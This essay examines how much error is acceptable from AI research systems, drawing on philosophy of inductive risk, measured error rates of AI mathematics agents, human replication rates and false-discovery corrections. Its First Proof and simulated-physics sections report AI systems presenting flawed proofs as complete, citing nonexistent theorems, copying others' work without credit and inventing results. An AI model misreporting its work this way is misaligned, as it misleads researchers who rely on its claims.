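If a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses from the worst of these boxes, about 51 will pass, and only one of those will be true. If errors in the tests are independent, retesting the 51 leaves two or three false hypotheses alongside the true one, and a third round usually removes the remaining false ones. The extra rounds add only about 55 tests to the original 1,000. A very low success rate can therefore be acceptable, but only if the laboratory repeats its tests independently.

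This also limits Popper's claim that origins do not matter. The origin of a theorem does not matter if its proof is correct, but an experiment can give the wrong answer, so a hypothesis from a source that is usually wrong needs more testing than the same hypothesis from a source that is usually right. Alexander partly concedes this, writing that if someone has 99 stupid ideas and one that seems good, the good one is more likely to have a hidden flaw. A reader also objected that misleading sources can disrupt people's thinking for long and damaging periods. Alexander mostly agreed and wished he had added more warnings.

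The argument for a looser standard is weakest where testing capacity is scarce. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and one in five of its researchers' ideas is right, so it makes ten discoveries a year on average. If it gives 30 of those tests to an AI system whose suggestions are right one time in twenty, the researchers' remaining 20 tests yield an average of four discoveries and the system's 30 yield 1.5. The laboratory loses 4.5 discoveries a year, even if its tests catch every error. To make up for this, a discovery from the AI system would have to be worth four times as much as one from the researchers.

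Some tests also do harm. Alexander suggests asking the box for cancer cures and trying them on rats and volunteers, but even a trial that correctly rejects a useless drug exposes its volunteers to that drug.

### Where discovery and justification overlap

To decide which suggestions to test, a laboratory that cannot test them all needs some evidence of how reliable they are. Rathkopf makes a similar point in reply to Duede. He argues that scientists choose which tools to follow based on their track record, their fit with established theory and how they have been validated, so justification begins before anyone tests a particular hypothesis. He notes that even AlphaFold's developers had to give theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions before any large-scale validation.

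Rathkopf also argues that people should judge the whole workflow, which includes the model and the procedures that filter its outputs or attach warnings to them. A model that hallucinates can be part of a reliable workflow if researchers know enough about the conditions in which it fails, even if they have not traced each error to its cause inside the network. On this account, an error tolerance should apply to the claims the workflow produces, and the model's own error rate matters only because it affects how many errors the rest of the workflow has to catch.

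Duede and Rathkopf disagree less than they first appear to. Duede accepts that an output needs justification once scientists treat it as a finding, and Rathkopf does not require every suggestion to be probable. The practical question is how often scientists independently test a suggestion before using it. In the knot example, the proof made the network irrelevant. But if researchers feed thousands of predicted values into their next study, they will never test most of them individually, so they must rely mainly on the workflow to protect against errors.

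In Rathkopf's account, researchers build filters and warnings from what they already know about the thing they are studying. He accepts that a reliable workflow may be impossible where they lack such knowledge. This is a problem for open-ended discovery, because researchers often lack it in new fields, where a good suggestion might be most valuable.

### Systems that rank research ideas

Developers are now building AI systems to help choose which ideas to test. Philosophers call an idea *pursuitworthy* if it is worth investigating. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* examines systems that recommend research ideas or predict future discoveries. For one of them, SciMuse, 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found 4,400 ideas generated by a language model. Nearly a quarter of the ideas scored four or five out of five. The developers then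 trained other models to predict these ratings, so that they could estimate how interesting an idea was without asking an expert.

Khosrowi mainly worries that such predictions can change what they predict. If researchers follow a system's recommendations, the topics it recommends will receive more study, and its predictions will come true whether or not those topics were worth studying. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a system on past research, which its predictions could not have influenced. But success in that test mainly shows that the system can predict what researchers would have done anyway.

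A recommendation system might speed up research that would have happened without it, lead people to good ideas they would have missed, or keep them from pursuing bad ones. It might also lead them to pursue bad ideas, or draw them away from good ideas it cannot produce. An error rate does not capture this last kind of loss, because nobody tests the neglected ideas.

Training on published papers adds another problem, because they reflect funding, fashion and social connections as well as merit, and unpublished work is missing. A system may correctly predict that a study will be done because well-connected researchers are likely to do it. Khosrowi warns against inferring that research is good because it is likely to be done. He adds that recommending unlikely research is no better without some independent standard of what is worth pursuing.

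These harms are possible but have not been observed, and Khosrowi describes the adoption of such systems as largely speculative for now. Measuring the systems' effects would require comparing research done with and without them. A funder could start by awarding a randomly chosen share of its grants without advice from such a system.

### Rudner's argument

A laboratory can treat suggestions loosely, but it eventually has to decide whether to accept one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives the classic argument that this decision involves ethics. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch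 of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question that way.

Other philosophers had pointed out that values influence which problems scientists study. Rudner thought this point was too weak, because an opponent could reply that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work begins. His argument puts a value judgment inside the scientific method. He still wanted scientists to be objective, and he wanted them to be precise about the value judgments they make. A laboratory does this when it writes down an error tolerance and the reasons for it.

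### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey rejects Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses at all. If the hypothesis is that a batch of vaccine is free of active polio virus, how serious an error would be depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. A scientific law has so many possible uses that there is no single degree of harm from being wrong about it. Jeffrey suggests that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to the people who use them. He presents this as where the argument leads, not as a fully satisfactory position.

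A laboratory that reports how likely its claim is to be wrong doesn't have to choose one tolerance for everyone who might use it. Suppose it reports that a claim about a wheat gene has a 15% chance of being wrong. A plant breeder with a tolerance of 71% can use the claim, while a seed company with a tolerance of 9% should not.

Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 85% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 85%, which could also be mistaken. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion on practical grounds. Part of her case concerns the form in which scientists have to report their results. For example, an adviser who has to describe a result as either "likely" or "very likely" must decide which error would be worse.

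Jeffrey's proposal also depends on the system being *well calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be right, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose an overconfident system gives 95% to claims that are right only 70% of the time. If the seed company gains $100,000 when it relies on a right claim and loses $1 million when it relies on a wrong one, it would expect to gain $45,000 per claim but would lose $230,000 on average.

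AI systems may struggle to supply the probabilities that Jeffrey's approach requires. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks reward guessing, which suggests that developers have had little incentive to make models express doubt. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman accept that AI systems cannot in general assess their own strengths and weaknesses, but argue that a discoverer does not need this ability. In 1967, Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year PhD student, noticed an odd signal from a radio telescope and did not know what to make of it. She kept collecting data, and the signal turned out to come from the first known pulsar. An AI system might also make a discovery without knowing how confident to be, but it could not then supply the required probability.

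People can sometimes supply the calibration that a system lacks. If a laboratory has found that a system's 95% claims are right 70% of the time, it can treat 95% as meaning 70%. This works only if the new claims resemble the old ones, which is never guaranteed in open-ended research. Rathkopf gives a similar warning about weather forecasts. When 30 of 100 simulations show rain, forecasters cannot conclude that the chance of rain is 30% until they have validated such figures against real weather. A laboratory can therefore use Jeffrey's solution if it has tracked the system's record on similar problems, but not if it has only the system's stated confidence.

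When nobody can justify a probability, statisticians can use other rules. Jeffrey discusses Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule, which is to choose the procedure with the smallest expected loss in the worst case, and calls it extreme pessimism. Under this rule, a laboratory that loses nothing by dropping a claim would have to drop every claim that could cause a loss.

### Judgments made before the result

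In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that inductive risk enters well before a scientist accepts a hypothesis or calculates its probability. Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as showing a tumour makes the chemical look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while counting it as healthy could leave the public exposed to a carcinogen. Scientists face similar choices when they select a statistical threshold or a model of how risk varies with dose.

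This is a serious problem for Jeffrey, because a probability depends on the data behind it. He could reply that pathologists should record doubtful slides as doubtful and carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. That is reasonable for a few known uncertainties, but much harder when an AI agent makes hundreds of small choices about which data to exclude, how to fill gaps and which model to fit. A laboratory that sets a tolerance only for the conclusion may not notice that the agent has consistently favoured one kind of error. It can at least have the agent record these choices, then repeat the analysis with different ones to see whether the conclusion changes.

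### Error in the pursuit of knowledge

There are reasons to avoid mistakes, and to risk them, besides the practical consequences. In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, William James distinguished the aim of believing what is true from the aim of avoiding error. A person could avoid all error by believing nothing, or believe every truth by believing everything, so anyone who cares about both aims has to decide how much error to risk for the sake of more truth.

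Isaac Levi developed this into an alternative to Rudner's view. He took up the dispute in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and argued that scientists can accept hypotheses by standards that come from the aims of inquiry, without weighing the practical consequences of each use. In his later work, accepting a hypothesis is a gamble in which the investigator risks error to gain information. When the possible answers are equally informative, a simple version of his rule gives each conclusion the score

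P − qs

Here P is the probability that the conclusion is right, s is the share of possible answers the conclusion leaves open, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for bolder investigators. Suppose exactly one of four genes protects wheat against drought, and the probabilities for genes A to D are 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%.

| Conclusion | Chance of being wrong | Score when q = 1 | Score when q = 0.3 |
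|---|---|---|---|
| It is A | 45% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| It is A or B | 15% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| It is A, B or C | 5% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| It is one of the four | 0% | 0 | 0.70 |

The bold investigator should conclude that the gene is A or B, with a 15% chance of error, while the cautious one should conclude only that it is A, B or C, with a 5% chance. Both accept some chance of error without considering money or harm to farmers, so even research for its own sake has an error tolerance above zero.

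The evidence does not determine q, so a field still has to choose how bold to be. Levi's rule also needs a complete list of possible answers, which open-ended research often lacks. Researchers can add "something else" to the list, but it is hard to say how probable or informative that answer is.

### The tolerance at each stage

Alexander's and Duede's arguments imply that almost any error rate is acceptable when an AI system *proposes* hypotheses, provided people treat the output as a list of suggestions. Jeffrey's calculation supports this for ideas that would be valuable enough if true. To address Khosrowi's concern, a laboratory would also need to measure the share of good ideas that the system leaves out. It could estimate this by checking how many of its own researchers' successful ideas the system fails to propose.

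The error limit for *pursuit* depends on what else the laboratory could test. In the laboratory with 50 tests a year, 80% of the researchers' own ideas are wrong. If the AI system's discoveries are worth no more than theirs, its suggestions should replace the researchers' ideas only if at most 80% of those suggestions are wrong. If its discoveries are worth four times as much, the limit rises to 95%. Rudner's argument matters little when a failed test wastes only time, but it applies fully to a trial that could injure volunteers.

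The positions differ most over acceptance. Duede's argument implies that a claim must meet the field's usual standard of justification even if an AI system had the idea. Rathkopf's implies a limit on errors in the output of the whole workflow. For Rudner, the limit depends on the harm a mistake would do, so a claim with many uses must either meet the strictest tolerance among them or carry a stated restriction on its use. Levi's approach would let a field set the limit according to how much risk of error it will accept in exchange for information. Jeffrey would set no limit at this stage and would report a probability. A journal would still have to decide whether to publish the claim, but it could print a well-supported probability beside it.

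Philosophers disagree much less about *acting* on a claim. Rudner and Jeffrey both make the required probability depend on what happens if the claim is wrong, and Levi's separate standard for accepting hypotheses does not remove the need to weigh harm before acting. Even Duede, the most permissive of these philosophers about discovery, thinks people may reasonably doubt that a diagnosis is justified if the doctor bases it on a network's output and cannot explain why the network produced it.

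## Error rates measured in AI research systems and in human research

Limits like these are useful only if someone can measure the error rate. Good measurements are scarce for AI research systems. Developers usually announce the problems their system solved, but not how many wrong answers it also gave. Most studies that count failures come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether an argument is correct.

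### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The most complete count involves Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for mathematical research. One part of it writes a proof, another part checks the proof, and a third revises it. They repeat this until the checker approves or the system reaches a limit on attempts. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Its checker approved 212 answers. Mathematicians graded these and reached a definite verdict on 200:

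| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and as intended, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct, as intended and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Aletheia's error rate depends on what counts as a success. It is 68.5% if any valid proof counts, 93.5% if the proof must answer the question Erdős intended, and 98% if the result must be new. Some of these failures occurred because Aletheia was not given the definitions the website uses, or because the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

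*From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 answers in the last two rows include solutions Aletheia found in the literature, and that nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Dividing 13 by 700 therefore does not give a success rate for proofs.

The miss rate of Aletheia's own checker, which approved 137 flawed answers, was at least 22%. The rate was 22% (137 of 625) if all 488 answers it did not approve were flawed, and higher if some of them were correct or if Aletheia gave no answer in some of those cases.

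The human verdicts are also uncertain. Most of the graders did not specialise in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to cut the list to 27 candidates for the specialists. Five mathematicians graded one early answer, and four accepted it. The fifth objected to a step that Aletheia had justified only by appeal to "standard comparison theorems", and the five still disagreed after debating it.

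The graders found it harder to establish whether an answer was new than whether it was correct. The count of apparently new results fell from nine to four as people found earlier work, and none of the drop was due to mathematical mistakes. Feng and colleagues think none of the four would merit a research paper on its own.

Aletheia did much better on problems with known answers. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that it answered 29 of 30 difficult competition-style problems, with an accuracy of 96% on those it answered. It answered fewer than 60% of an internal set of PhD-level exercises, with an accuracy of just over 82%. Among the answers it gave, the error rate was therefore about 4% on competition problems, 18% on exercises and 68.5% on open problems. Differences between versions of the system may explain part of the gap, but a laboratory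 that had relied on the first two figures would have greatly underestimated the error rate on open problems.

### First Proof

For the Erdős problems, nobody could be sure that the answer was not already in the model's training data. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *First Proof* by publishing, in February, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had never made public. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They did not grade the entries, so each developer had to judge its own.

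OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and initially considered six of the proofs likely to be correct. Within a week it withdrew one of them, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the other five still had "a high chance of being correct". One in six of the proofs it had backed was therefore wrong, even though it had consulted experts. Its staff had also asked the model to clarify some proofs and chosen the best of several attempts at others.

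Google DeepMind entered two versions of Aletheia in FirstProof. Both answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that most of the experts they consulted accepted at least one answer to each of the six. Some of those experts had ties to Google. The experts were unanimous on all but one problem, where five of seven accepted the proof. The other two found no mistake but thought some steps needed more detail.

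Between them, the two versions of the system answered all six problems correctly, but one was right on four and the other on five, so 3 of the 12 answers failed. One contained a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one used an outdated meaning of a technical term. To get six correct answers, someone had to know which version to believe on each problem. A user without that expertise would have faced an error rate of 25%.

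Twelve answers are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the answers are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 5%, a laboratory would need to check 59 randomly chosen answers and find no errors.

In the early summer, the organisers held a stricter test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were academic programs that call publicly available models many times. Thirty experts graded the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts read each proof.

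For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that earned a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system got six or seven "basically right", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. That system cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organisers chose problems that several leading models had failed to solve in preliminary tests, so these systems would probably do better on routine research questions.

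Some systems flagged their failures, while others produced false claims. On a problem about equations with random terms, one system produced a flawless proof by a new route, and two others labelled their proofs incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete but misquoted a theorem at the hardest step, and the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to spot the error. On another problem, it cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

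A user loses little by discarding an admitted failure, but might rely on a false claim of success. OpenAI may have made such claims more likely by instructing the model not to return until it had a complete proof.

The referees also flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 proofs. Three systems solved a geometry problem by closely following a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without giving him proper credit. One of them copied parts of his argument almost line by line. All three proofs passed, because the organisers had asked the referees to give most weight to correctness. The organisers note that journal referees would probably have rejected the copied proof at once if a person had submitted it.

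Abouzaid told the news service of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and difficult ones only briefly.

These figures are for models that developers have since superseded with stronger ones. The newest mathematical results often have no measured error rate. OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes about half of the manuscripts as unverified at release.

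### Experiments and data analysis

Outside mathematics, researchers often measure errors in simulated worlds, where they know the right answer and can hide it from the system. In one test from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, an agent had to discover an altered law of physics, such as a false version of gravity. It could choose the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, then observe the resulting force. Another AI model then judged whether the agent's law was mathematically equivalent to the hidden one.

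An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, found the right law in 47% of trials. The study also sorted the agent's mistakes in 243 runs into four types, but does not state who did the sorting:

- In 25% of runs, the agent made claims that its own data did not support, for example by misreading or inventing results.
- In 17%, it explored too narrow a range of hypotheses.
- In 16%, it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it.
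- In other runs, it had a sound idea but carried it out incorrectly, for example by copying a formula wrongly.

A program made the agent keep an explicit record of its hypotheses and the evidence for each. This reduced the first three figures to 20%, 15% and 10% and raised the success rate to 61%. The largest improvement was in how readily the agent abandoned a hypothesis.

The overall rates combine very different results for easy and hard problems. Without the added program, the agent found 86% of the simplest laws and less than 4% of the hardest. A laboratory that knew only that the agent fails about half the time would expect far too many failures on easy problems and far too few on hard ones.

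Newer models were not always better. With the same basic agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash found 38% of the physical laws, compared with 47% for the older Flash-Lite model. On a test about enzyme reactions, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88% and Flash-Lite 64%, although the newer model's instructions were slightly clearer. A laboratory that changes models needs to measure the error rate again on its own kind of problem.

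Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), tested agents on a task closer to real discovery. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

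Two papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and a rejected paper may still contain true claims. The original authors were good judges because they knew the questions unusually well, but they might also have favoured their own approach. The result does show that running experiments successfully is not enough to produce research that experts accept.

A similar distinction matters for Kosmos, an AI system that conducts a long investigation and reports its findings at the end. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system on classifying variable stars. The classifier that Kosmos built had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type of star) of 85.1%, compared with 83.6% for a classifier based on features chosen by human experts. This comparison measures the quality of a tool Kosmos built, not how many statements in a Kosmos report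 are true. Measuring that would require separate checks of the data analysis, the literature summary and the conclusions drawn from both.

### Error rates in human research

Human research does not have a single error rate either. The best-known evidence is from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of researchers who repeated about 100 published psychology experiments and reported the results in 2015. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, sets out how the success rate depended on the definition of success:

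| Definition of a successful replication | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The new result was statistically significant in the same direction | 36% |
| The replication team judged that the finding had replicated | 39% |
| The original effect size fell within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The old and new data together were significant in the original direction | 68% |

The failure rate for the same experiments therefore ranges from 32% to 64%, depending on the measure. This is not the share of false findings, because a replication can fail when the original claim is true. For example, Lee notes that a smaller follow-up study can find an effect of the same size but have too few participants for it to be statistically significant. The last measure can also count a false claim as replicated, because it reuses the original data, which journals may have published partly because a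 lucky result made the effect look large.

Lee also cites low replication rates in biomedicine and economics. In one survey she describes, 70% of scientists had tried and failed to reproduce another researcher's experiment.

A Stanford-led team used an AI system to count objective errors in papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The average was 3.8 per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, though some of the reported errors may not be real and the system may have missed others. SAI Labs also used AI to try to reproduce the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. If an AI system cannot reproduce a result, the paper may be wrong, or the system may have made a mistake.

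### Why the figures are hard to compare

Mathematicians found fundamental flaws in 68.5% of Aletheia's graded answers, and 64% of the psychology experiments failed to produce a significant result in the same direction. These figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that AI mathematics and psychology research are about equally unreliable.

The three figures count different things. The Aletheia figure is a share of proofs, the psychology figure is a share of experiments, and the NeurIPS figure is the number of errors per paper. The NeurIPS average of 5.9 does not show how many papers reach a false conclusion, because a paper could have six mistakes in minor calculations and still be right about its main claim, or have one mistake that invalidates that claim.

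The psychology experiments had also passed more checks than Aletheia's answers. Researchers had thought the experiments worth submitting, and referees and editors had accepted them, while the answers had passed only Aletheia's own checker. A comparable error rate for mathematicians would include all the failed proofs on their whiteboards, which nobody counts.

This selection can have a large effect. If 68.5% of human drafts were also wrong, and referees accepted 5% of the wrong ones and rejected 20% of the correct ones, only about 12% of the published papers would be wrong. Likewise, after the mathematicians graded Aletheia's answers, four apparently new results remained, and no one had reported a fundamental flaw in any of them.

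The kinds of error differ too. Unlike a flawed proof, which was wrong from the start, an experiment can mislead careful researchers by chance. AI systems also seem more likely than human researchers to present old results as new. Nine of Aletheia's 13 correct answers were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues consider this very unusual for human mathematicians, and suggest that many of the solutions were so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them.

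A measured error rate depends on how thoroughly people check for errors. When Queen and colleagues gave scientists AI agents that could search the full record of an investigation, the scientists found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. A thoroughly audited system can therefore look worse than a briefly reviewed one, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

A fair comparison would require people and AI systems to attempt the same problems, and referees to grade the results without knowing who wrote them. The second round of First Proof came close, with blind grading and a human proof for every problem, but the contributors had submitted only problems they had already solved. Each human proof had also been through one referee, and the contributors had revised some of them. To measure a human error rate, the organisers would need to give other mathematicians the problems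 without the answers and include their attempts in the blind grading.

### Should AI only have to match the human error rate?

One proposal, which has some merit, is to accept AI systems in research once they make errors no more often than people do. The tolerable error rate depends on the benefit of a correct claim and the harm from a wrong one, and these are the same whether a person or a machine makes the claim. If a laboratory replaces a human analyst with an AI system that does the same amount of work, goes through the same checks and makes the same kinds of mistake equally often, the laboratory will end up with no more errors than before. If it demanded perfection from the system, it would give up useful results to meet a standard it never applied to its staff.

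The rate at which human researchers make errors does not establish how much error is acceptable. If AI systems only had to match the replication rates of the psychology experiments, between a third and two thirds of their findings could fail to replicate. Many psychologists regard those rates as a problem to fix, so they would be an odd target for a new technology.

The human error rate can also change. If the AI-assisted counts are right, a system held to the error rate of the average NeurIPS paper could make 55% more errors per paper in 2025 than in 2021. The counts do not show what caused the increase. If careless use of AI contributed to it, the errors that the standard was meant to limit would have loosened the standard.

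The most common objection is that an AI system with the same error rate as human researchers will produce a hundred times as many errors if it produces a hundred times as many claims. Suppose a field publishes 100 claims a year and 20 are wrong. If AI raises the total to 10,000 claims at the same error rate, 2,000 will be wrong. To keep the number of errors at 20, the error rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.2%.

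This does not defeat the proposal, because the number of correct claims has also risen, from 80 to 8,000. If each correct claim is still as valuable and each wrong one still as harmful, the total benefit has also risen a hundredfold, and a field that was better off with the original 100 claims is better off with the 10,000. The objection requires a reason to think harm will grow faster than benefit.

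Even if an AI system matches the human error rate, it can increase the share of published claims that are wrong and uncorrected, because people's capacity to correct errors may stay the same as output grows. Suppose 20% of claims are wrong at publication, and researchers in the field have time to find and withdraw 15 wrong claims a year. With 100 claims a year, 5 of the remaining 85 are wrong, or about 6%. With 10,000, 1,985 of the remaining 9,985 are wrong, or about 20%.

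The benefit of each additional correct claim may also shrink faster than the harm of each additional wrong one. A plant breeder can use only so many drought-resistance genes, so the eight-thousandth correct claim is probably worth less than the eightieth. In the wheat example, where the harm of a wrong claim was set at 40, the tolerance would fall from 71% to 17% if the value of another correct claim fell from 100 to 8. An error rate of 20%, well within the original tolerance, would then be too high. A hundredfold increase in risky decisions would also reach any limit on irreversible harm a hundred times as fast.

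AI systems can match the average human error rate and still make errors that are less independent. If 100 laboratories each have a separate 20% chance of choosing a faulty method, about 20 will usually choose it, and the other laboratories' results may expose the mistake. If all 100 rely on the same AI model, and the model has a 20% chance of giving all of them the faulty method, the average error rate is still 20%. But when the model is wrong, every laboratory makes the same mistake, and none has a different result that could expose it.

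Real systems share some, but not all, of their mistakes. In the second round of First Proof, two systems built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted the same probability problem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that both relied on a comparison lemma and an estimate that did not appear in the papers they cited. A laboratory that treated their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

AI errors may also be harder to find than human ones. Suppose half of all drafts are wrong, human and AI alike, and referees reject 20% of the correct ones. If AI systems write more convincingly than people about steps they cannot justify, referees might miss 5% of the wrong human drafts but 20% of the wrong AI drafts. About 6% of the human work they accept would then be wrong, compared with 20% of the AI work. A laboratory should therefore compare the error rates that remain after review, and count serious kinds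 of error separately, including plagiarism and invented theorems.

Matching human performance is a reasonable minimum for a system that takes over existing work at the same volume. A laboratory that wants to produce far more claims, or use them for something riskier, has to calculate an error tolerance for that use. The seed company's limit of 9%, for example, would be the same even if human researchers were wrong 20% of the time.

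## Controlling false findings when a system produces thousands of candidates

A limit like the seed company's 9% is hard to meet when a system proposes thousands of hypotheses and few of them are true. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 hypotheses about wheat genes, of which 1% are true, and the laboratory runs a statistical test on each. The test has a *power* of 80%, meaning it detects 80% of real effects, and a false-positive rate of 5%. It passes 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. The residual error rate is therefore 86%, because 495 of the 575 findings are false.

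Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p-value* is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there is no effect. The probability that the finding is wrong also depends on the base rate of true effects, although people often mistake the p-value for that probability.

The base rate, or the share of hypotheses that are true, tends to fall as a search widens. A breeder who can test ten genes a year picks the ten most plausible, while a system that can test every gene doesn't have to choose. If 1% of the hypotheses were true in both cases, a batch of 100 would have the same error rate on average as a batch of thousands.

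Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this argument about science in general. By his formula, which is equivalent to the one for the residual error rate, a significant finding is more likely true than false only if the test's power, multiplied by the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is greater than the false-positive rate. In his example, geneticists run a study with 60% power to test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and ten of the links are real. A significant result then has about a 0.12% chance of being true. He estimates that findings from a large, well-run trial of a treatment with an even chance of working are true about 85% of the time.

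Ioannidis also showed that findings become less reliable when many teams test the same hypotheses and any one success counts. If ten AI agents each tested the 10,000 wheat hypotheses on separate data, nearly all the true hypotheses would pass at least one agent's test, but so would about 40% of the false ones. About 98% of the combined findings would be false.

In a comment on Ioannidis's paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims were more common than many people suspected. But they thought his proof was partly circular, because his model assumed that even the best studies could provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold. A p-value of one in a million is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04, and the usual remedies for large searches rely on that difference.

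### Adjusting the threshold to the search

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests and an overall limit of 5%, a candidate passes only if its p-value is below 0.000005. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%.

This is stricter than most laboratories need, since they can usually live with a few false findings among many true ones. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead. Their procedure has four steps:

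1. Choose a limit, q, for the false discovery rate.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the kth p-value with qk/m.
4. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. Accept that hypothesis and every one above it in the list.

Here is the procedure for ten hypotheses and a limit of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (0.05 × rank/10) | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
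| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | No | No |

The procedure accepts four hypotheses. The third is over its own limit but is accepted because the fourth is within its limit. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept six. If all ten hypotheses were false, about 0.2 of them would have p-values below 0.02 by chance. Four p-values are that low, so at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses (0.2 of 4) should be false.

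Applied to the 10,000 wheat hypotheses, the rules give roughly these results on average, if the estimates follow a normal distribution and all the real effects are the same size:

| Rule | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, limit 50% | 50 | 49 | 50% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, limit 10% | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, limit 5% | 11 | 0.6 | 5% |
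| Bonferroni, limit 5% | 4 | 0.05 | 1% |

A laboratory can set q to its error tolerance and see how many more discoveries it would miss under a stricter limit. If it only wants leads for further testing, 50 true findings among 99 may be better than 18 among 20. However, the limit applies to the average over many uses of the procedure, so a single batch can exceed it. Within a batch, the weakest accepted claims are more likely to be false than the average one. The original guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

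The laboratory can recover the missed discoveries by collecting more data. To detect 80% of the true effects at the Bonferroni threshold, it would need about 3.7 times as much data per hypothesis.

### Thresholds in physics and genetics

Particle physicists have long used a very strict threshold because their searches are so large. They usually claim a discovery only if the data are at least five standard deviations from what they would expect without the new particle. Chance alone would produce such a large excess about once in 3.5 million tries. In the 1960s, physicists were examining thousands of graphs a year for bumps that might be new particles. Arthur Rosenfeld argued in 1968 that chance would regularly produce convincing bumps in so many graphs, and advised waiting for effects of nearly five standard deviations.

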